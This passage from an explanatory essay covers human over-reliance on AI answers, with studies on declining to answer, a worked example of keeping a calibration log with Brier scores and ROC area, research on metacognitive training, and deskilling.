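Studies 2 to 4 also tested whether money would get people to say "I don't know" again. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, they were told about these incentives once, at the start. In Study 3, a reminder appeared with every question. Study 4 kept the reminder but displayed the AI's answer automatically, as some search engines do. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

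| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Even without AI, people answered "I don't know" less often in Study 2 than in the other studies, possibly because asking for a confidence rating encourages guessing. Stakes had no reliable effect on how often people gave this answer in Study 2. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes raised the rate by six points among people with AI, but it remained far below the rate among people without AI.

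In Study 3, the stakes also made people who could choose whether to consult the AI do so less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. With AI available, stakes raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. So the money made some people rely on themselves, but they were more likely to try their own answer than to admit they didn't know.

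Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on "I don't know" responses, but they did not find this in any of the three studies. A loss of 10 cents is very small, and larger stakes might have a stronger effect.

In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake lost money, on average, by answering questions when they could have written "I don't know". They were right on 16% of questions, declined 8% and were wrong on 76%. Their average loss was 6 cents per question, or about 36 cents over the six, whereas writing "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing. People without AI lost about 3 cents in total.

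### A lower threshold or a higher estimate?

With these payments, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. People in Study 2 who had access to AI and had money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If we read that as a probability, answering made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was overestimating their chance of being right.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. They cite Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in which people withhold an answer when their confidence falls below a threshold, and raise that threshold when mistakes have worse consequences. But on that account, people can also stop saying "I don't know" because their confidence has risen above an unchanged threshold. The 36 to 46 point increase in confidence in Study 2 seems large enough to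 explain most of the effect without a lower threshold.

A person who has become willing to answer with less confidence needs a reminder that mistakes have consequences, while a person who is too confident needs a better estimate of how often the AI is wrong. To find out which has changed, researchers could compare how often people decline to answer with and without AI when they report the same confidence. If people with AI decline less often, their threshold for answering has dropped. This comparison would not show how right the AI's answer felt when it first appeared, because people rated their confidence after answering.

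### Would a reliable AI have the same effect?

Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what people know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI got wrong. Someone who expected the AI to be right about films 80% of the time would expect to earn 6 cents per question by copying its answers.

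The experiments are good evidence that people rarely suspend judgment when they can get an AI's answer, even to a question they know nothing about, but poor evidence of how much harm this does in ordinary use. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the same six questions right, according to the researchers' own list of acceptable answers. A person who copied either model's answers would have earned 40 cents and been right never to write "I don't know".

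Nobody has tested whether people give up answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They probably would, since people who accept nearly everything from an unreliable AI have no obvious reason to accept less from a reliable one. They would then do well on five of the film questions and be confidently wrong about the sixth, about Monica's vehicle.

The correct answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Step 3.5 Flash's answer was a Fiat 500, GPT-5.5's was a scooter, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's was that she has no car and takes the bus. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was a different Toyota, with a citation to an online database of cars in films. Each answer is plausible, so someone who saw only one might have no feeling of error. But at most one of the four can be right, so anyone who asked two of these models would have had a good reason to suspend judgment. Asking a second model takes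 little effort. This check is more useful when the models disagree, because two models can make the same mistake.

### When to accept without checking

It is often best to accept an AI's answer without checking it. Suppose Nina asks an AI 50 small questions a week, such as which of two words suits a sentence. The AI is wrong 2% of the time, each mistake loses her ten minutes, and each check takes two minutes. Checking every answer would take 100 minutes a week and prevent one mistake, saving her ten minutes.

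She shouldn't check even the answers that feel wrong. With the alarm rates from the first chatbot experiment, a feeling of error would raise the chance that an answer is wrong to about 5%. Accepting the answer unchecked would then lose her about half a minute on average, which is less than the two minutes a check takes. A person who follows this policy will sometimes accept a wrong answer despite a feeling of error, and a researcher who looked only at that answer would count it as over-reliance.

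Overruling a reliable AI is also risky. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study would have done better to follow the AI when its estimates were close to 0% or 100%. If Nina's judgment is worse than the AI's on some kind of question, replacing its answers with hers without outside evidence will add mistakes on average.

The main danger in accepting errors that seem minor is that they may do more harm later. If Nina asks how many grams are in a cup of flour and makes one cake, a mistake ruins only that cake. If she prints the figure in a cookbook, a mistake ruins a cake for every reader, so she should check it even if the chance of error is tiny. Harm to other people also counts. When a guest with a nut allergy is coming to dinner, reading the label on a jar of sauce takes ten seconds, and she should read it however reliable the AI is and however right its answer feels.

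## How to test and improve your own monitoring

Nina can find out how far to trust her feelings about an AI's answers by writing them down and later checking which answers were right. For each answer, she needs to record how likely she thinks it is to be right, whether anything about it feels wrong, and whether it turned out to be right. She has to write down the first two before she checks, because once she knows an answer was wrong, she can easily persuade herself that she had doubts all along.

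### Keeping the record

A few invented entries show what the record might look like.

| Question to the AI | Unease | Confidence | Why she checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this pump fit my dishwasher? | No | 90% | Die roll | Right |
| How much notice does my lease require? | Yes, "a week seems short" | 60% | Unease | Wrong |
| What year did the town museum open? | No | 90% | Die roll | Wrong |
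| Which of these two words suits the sentence? | No | 90% | Not checked | Unknown |

The museum entry is the most useful because it records a wrong answer that felt right. Nina found the error only because she had rolled a die to decide whether to check. If she checked only the answers that made her uneasy, her record would contain only errors she had sensed, and she would conclude that she senses every error.

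Someone testing her own monitoring doesn't have to check every answer. She could check all the answers that made her uneasy and roll a die for each of the others, checking the answer if she rolls a 1 or a 2. Each answer checked this way represents about three that felt right. If she checks 10 of 30 answers that felt right and finds two errors, she can estimate that there are about six among the 30. The choice has to be random because if she picked the answers that were easiest to look up, she might mostly be testing questions that are also easy for the AI.

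Nina should check each answer against an outside source, not the same chatbot. She should also decide in advance how to treat answers that are partly right, for example by counting an answer as wrong if the mistake would have changed what she did. If she can't find out whether an answer was right, she should write "unknown".

The percentage in the record is her confidence, not her feeling of rightness. If she also rates how right her first impression feels, from 1 to 7, that rating should go in a separate column. She can test whether her ratings are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but she can't tell whether a 6 is overconfident, because a 6 isn't a probability.

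Steyvers and Peters point out that people may have good reason to report less confidence than they feel, for instance when a confident mistake would be especially harmful. In the record, though, Nina should give her honest estimate and consider the harm only when she decides whether to check.

### A log of 40 answers

Suppose Nina has checked 40 answers. Thirty felt right, and she rated each 90%. The other ten made her uneasy, and she rated each 60%. Real ratings would vary more, but using two values keeps the arithmetic simple.

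| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt right (90%) | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Uneasy (60%) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The simplest measure of calibration is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average confidence − share correct

Her average confidence is (30 × 90% + 10 × 60%) ÷ 40 = 82.5%, but 75% of the answers were correct, so she was overconfident by 7.5 percentage points. All of the overconfidence came from the answers she rated 90%, of which only 80% were correct. Her 60% ratings were accurate, since 60% of those answers were correct.

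The Brier score measures how far each rating was from what happened. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

| | Number | Squared gap for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 90%, correct | 24 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Rated 90%, wrong | 6 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 4.86 |
| Rated 60%, correct | 6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Rated 60%, wrong | 4 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | 1.44 |

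Nina's total is 7.5, so her score is 7.5 ÷ 40 = 0.1875. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Nearly two-thirds of Nina's total comes from the six errors that felt right, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Someone who had said 75% for all 40 answers would also have scored 0.1875. Nina's unease gave her some useful information, but she lost the whole benefit by rating the other answers too high. If she had rated them 80% instead of 90%, her score would have been 0.18.

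The third measure, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, assesses resolution. Steyvers and Peters explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A rating that carries no information gives 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

Nina's 30 correct and 10 wrong answers make 300 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher rating in 24 × 4 = 96 pairs, and the ratings are equal in 24 × 6 + 6 × 4 = 168. The area is therefore (96 + 168 ÷ 2) ÷ 300 = 0.60.

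When there are only two ratings, there is a shortcut. Nina's unease marked 4 of the 10 errors (40%) and 6 of the 30 correct answers (20%), so:

area = (1 + share of errors marked − share of correct answers marked) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.60

The curve plots the share of errors marked against the share of correct answers marked, for each rating she could use as a cutoff. Her feelings separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance, but they missed most of the errors.

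### How uncertain the figures are

The sample is small, with only forty answers and ten errors, so the table gives rough 95% ranges. If she repeated the exercise many times with similar questions, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

| | In the log | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Overconfidence | 7.5 points | −3 to 23 points |
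| Share of errors that caused unease | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Share of correct answers that caused unease | 20% | 10% to 37% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.77 |

Nina could be badly overconfident or slightly underconfident, and her unease could be quite useful or worthless. If she had picked ten of the 40 answers at random, she would have had about a one in five chance of catching four or more of the errors.

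If the proportions stayed the same, she would need about 125 answers before either her overconfidence or her resolution was clearly more than luck. She should hesitate to split the log by subject, because she can learn almost nothing from three history errors about how well she senses errors in that subject. She should also start a new log when she switches models, because the new model's mistakes may feel different.

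Even a rough log is better than borrowing figures from an experiment on other people. In Nina's log, 40% of the answers that made her uneasy were wrong, compared with 20% of those that felt right. If a mistake would cost her $100 and a check costs $15, she should check even the answers that feel right, because accepting one unchecked would cost her $20 on average. If a check costs $30, she should check only when she feels uneasy.

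### Less confidence or better discrimination

Nina could try to become less confident overall or to get better at telling good answers from bad ones. The table compares her log with two altered versions. In the first, she lowers every rating by 7.5 points. In the second, she keeps her 90% and 60% ratings and still feels uneasy about ten answers, but eight of them are errors.

| | Original log | Every rating lower | More accurate unease |
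|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 7.5 points | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.182 | 0.1275 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Errors found by checking the ten uneasy answers | 4 | 4 | 8 |

General distrust eliminates her overconfidence but doesn't help her find more errors, because she still ranks the answers in the same order. Unease that tracks errors more accurately doubles the number she finds but leaves her just as overconfident. Someone who looked only at overconfidence would wrongly conclude that distrust had solved the problem.

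Calibration is fairly easy to correct once the log is long enough. If the answers Nina rates at 90% are consistently right 80% of the time, she can read her "90%" as 80% without having to change how confident she feels.

Resolution is harder to improve. Nina could look for something shared by the six errors that felt right. If five of them involved dates, she could check every date, even when it feels right. But six errors will often have something in common by chance, so she should test the rule on the next 40 answers, not on the ones she based it on. A rule like this improves her choice of what to check, even if her feelings never become more accurate.

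### What training achieves

Studies of training mostly show the same split. In one, syllogism training taught students what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and that the same premises can fit more than one situation. Their answers became more accurate and they were less overconfident, but their resolution did not improve. Ackerman and Thompson, who describe that study, also report that people were less overconfident on logic problems when they had unlimited time, and when experimenters presented the problems as the main task instead of as practice.

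In the largest test of practice with feedback, Haddara and Rahnev's *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (2022), feedback did not help people learn which feelings to trust. In the first experiment, 443 people judged whether a grid held more Xs or more Os and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half learned after each judgment whether it was correct. After 330 judgments, this group's confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than the other group's. In a second experiment, 60 people made 3,500 judgments over seven days, and feedback still made no difference to how well confidence separated right from wrong answers.

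Feedback did help in another way. In the group that received it, people who were better at the task tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.27), while in the group without feedback, skill and confidence were unrelated (0.006). Haddara and Rahnev call this better calibration, but they measured it across people, so the correlation doesn't show whether anyone's average confidence matched their accuracy. The benefit disappeared when the same people did a nearly identical task without feedback, judging red and blue circles.

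*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known positive result. Over eight sessions, 61 people each made 2,160 judgments about which of two images was brighter. The researchers adjusted the difficulty throughout so that everyone got about 75% right. After every 27 judgments, 29 people received points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, calculated as one minus the Brier score. The other 32 received points for the difficulty level they reached.

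The group that received feedback on its confidence improved its score, while the other group's score fell. The improvement carried over to a memory task that nobody had trained on. Carpenter and colleagues also found that participants' confidence distinguished right from wrong judgments better than before, but they could not tell from their data whether this gain carried over to memory. Steyvers and Peters cite the study as evidence that training can improve both kinds of accuracy.

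In *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022), Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues identified two problems with this result. The first session offered no rewards for good ratings, so people may simply have taken more care once the rewards began. The meaning of the confidence scale also changed. With two images to choose from, a pure guess had a 50% chance of being right, and in the first session people would naturally have rated it "very low confidence". But the scoring rule treated that rating as a 0% chance of being right.

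Under this rule, a guess rated "very low confidence" earns 0.5 on average. A guess with the next rating up, which counts as a 33% chance, earns 0.72. Once the researchers had explained the scoring, people could do better just by raising their ratings, without knowing any more about which judgments were wrong. Their confidence did rise sharply at the very start of training.

Rouy and colleagues reanalyzed the original data and found that the gain in resolution had also appeared by the first training session. After that, the trained group did not improve reliably more than the other group. They then repeated the training with 18 new people, with rewards in every session and a scale on which the lowest rating meant a guess. These people did not improve, and the results were about six times as likely if the training had no effect on resolution as if it had one.

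Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. In their simulations, raising everyone's confidence improved the calibration score but lowered measured resolution, whereas the real participants' resolution rose. Rouy and colleagues suggest that people may use two ratings more consistently than four, so a shift to the top of the scale could make their resolution look better.

The replication is also inconclusive because it was small, it used the original study's comparison group, and its participants may have started out too good to improve much. Still, weeks of practice can't easily explain the sudden gain at the start of training. It is too early to count on this kind of training to improve resolution.

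These are also judgments about letters and brightness, where there is little to learn about why an answer is right or wrong. An AI's mistakes may have recognizable causes, such as confusing two people with the same name. Nina might learn to notice these even if nobody can learn to notice their own errors about brightness. But there is no reason to expect that learning to notice one kind of mistake would help her with other kinds.

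### Feedback for people who use AI

*Beyond Awareness* tested giving people feedback on their confidence before they worked with an AI. In the first of two studies, 128 people made 20 predictions about other people's incomes and learned whether each prediction was correct and whether they were overconfident. About 91% were overconfident. In the second study, 159 people received similar feedback, with extra information about their calibration, and then made 20 more predictions with or without an AI.

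The feedback alone did not make people more accurate or better calibrated on the later predictions. People who answered first and then saw an AI's advice became better calibrated than those who had no AI, but the researchers attribute this to people matching their predictions and confidence too closely to the AI's rather than assessing its advice carefully. A person who copies an AI's well-calibrated ratings will look well calibrated too, without being any better at sensing when the AI is wrong.

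Feedback on whether answers are right can at least teach people how much to trust an AI overall. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth tested how much people still relied on it.

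| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded people who saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Persuaded people who did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer in four conversations of up to five minutes each was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so feedback mainly served to expose the bad chatbot. In everyday use, nobody reveals the correct answer after each conversation, which is a good reason to keep a log.

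People can know that an adviser is usually right without knowing when it is wrong. In the first experiment, 24 people had a chatbot that was right four times and then argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved an average of 46 points toward the false answer, close to the 45-point average for everyone whose chatbot had been right before. Feedback had given them no reason to doubt the chatbot, and they relied on it just as much when it was wrong. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people started out very confident in their own answer.

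The most encouraging result for resolution is still the effect of rewards and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, though it might not extend beyond trick problems.

Lower confidence can still be useful when resolution stays the same. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict from five facts whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they rarely did. They were highly overconfident and performed worse than the equation. In two experiments, neither learning the correct answers nor ordinary feedback on calibration reduced their overconfidence. In a third, enhanced calibration feedback reduced it, and people then relied on the equation more and made better judgments.

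In this case, people were overconfident in themselves, and becoming less confident led them to use a better source. If Nina is overconfident in an AI, lowering that confidence could lead her to check more answers against the manual. Either change helps only if the new source is better than the old one.

### Knowledge and practice

People sense an error only when it conflicts with something they know, so learning more about a subject is probably the most reliable way to sense more errors in it. Suppose an AI works out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 and gives 5/8, when the correct answer is 5/16. Someone out of practice with fractions may not sense the error, but someone used to them may feel that 5/8 is wrong before working anything out, because the part in brackets is less than a half and multiplying it by 5/6 makes it smaller still.

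Relying on an AI may wear away the knowledge people need to judge it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on how people perform after an AI's help ends. Two used fractions and the third used reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 beside the problems for most of a session of about 15 minutes, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. The others worked alone throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and nobody lost money for wrong answers.

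| Last three problems | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. As a result, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group, compared with only 122 of 163 in the other, and the AI group included more people who struggled with fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people by a test they took before the AI appeared, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping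 was no longer statistically reliable, though it was in the reading experiment.

How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, even though the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

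*Designing Against Deskilling* gives better evidence on this point because it randomly assigned learners to receive feedback on how they used the AI. While practicing fractions, those who received feedback saw a summary of how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of solving problems in a later test without AI by about 50%. For a learner with an even chance of solving a problem, that would mean a 60% chance. Offering more points for using less help made no detectable difference.

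The feedback improved people's arithmetic but made no significant difference to how well they judged it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, and so lose the ability to judge themselves accurately. They did not measure this, and *Designing Against Deskilling* does not support it so far, because its groups, including the one without AI, did not differ significantly in how well they judged their arithmetic. A single session may be too short to show such a loss.

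None of these experiments tested whether people became worse at sensing an AI's errors. That possibility is an inference from two claims, that using an AI for answers leaves people with less practice and that people with less practice notice fewer mistakes. The experiments support the first claim only over a few minutes. People don't forget how fractions work in fifteen minutes, so those who had the AI probably did worse because they had practiced less or were less willing to make an effort.

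Becoming less willing to make an effort could harm people even if they keep their knowledge. A person who feels uneasy about an answer still has to work through it to find the mistake. Someone used to getting answers immediately may notice that something is wrong and accept the answer anyway.

Some evidence covers longer periods. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a study in which experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI after months of using it. Spotting a growth is more like noticing that something is wrong than solving fractions is. But the study was observational, so something else that changed over those months may explain the decline. The same paper cites an experiment in which high-school students practiced mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They did worse on a later exam than students who had practiced without it, and did not realize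 that their performance had suffered.

If people don't notice such a decline, Nina can't rely on feeling that her skills are slipping. She could instead answer ten questions without help every month, in subjects where she often judges an AI's advice, and add the results to her log. Nobody has tested this routine, and the score on ten questions will vary a good deal by chance. But if her unaided scores fall over several months, she should stop relying on her older figures for how often she senses an error, because she recorded them when she knew the subject better.
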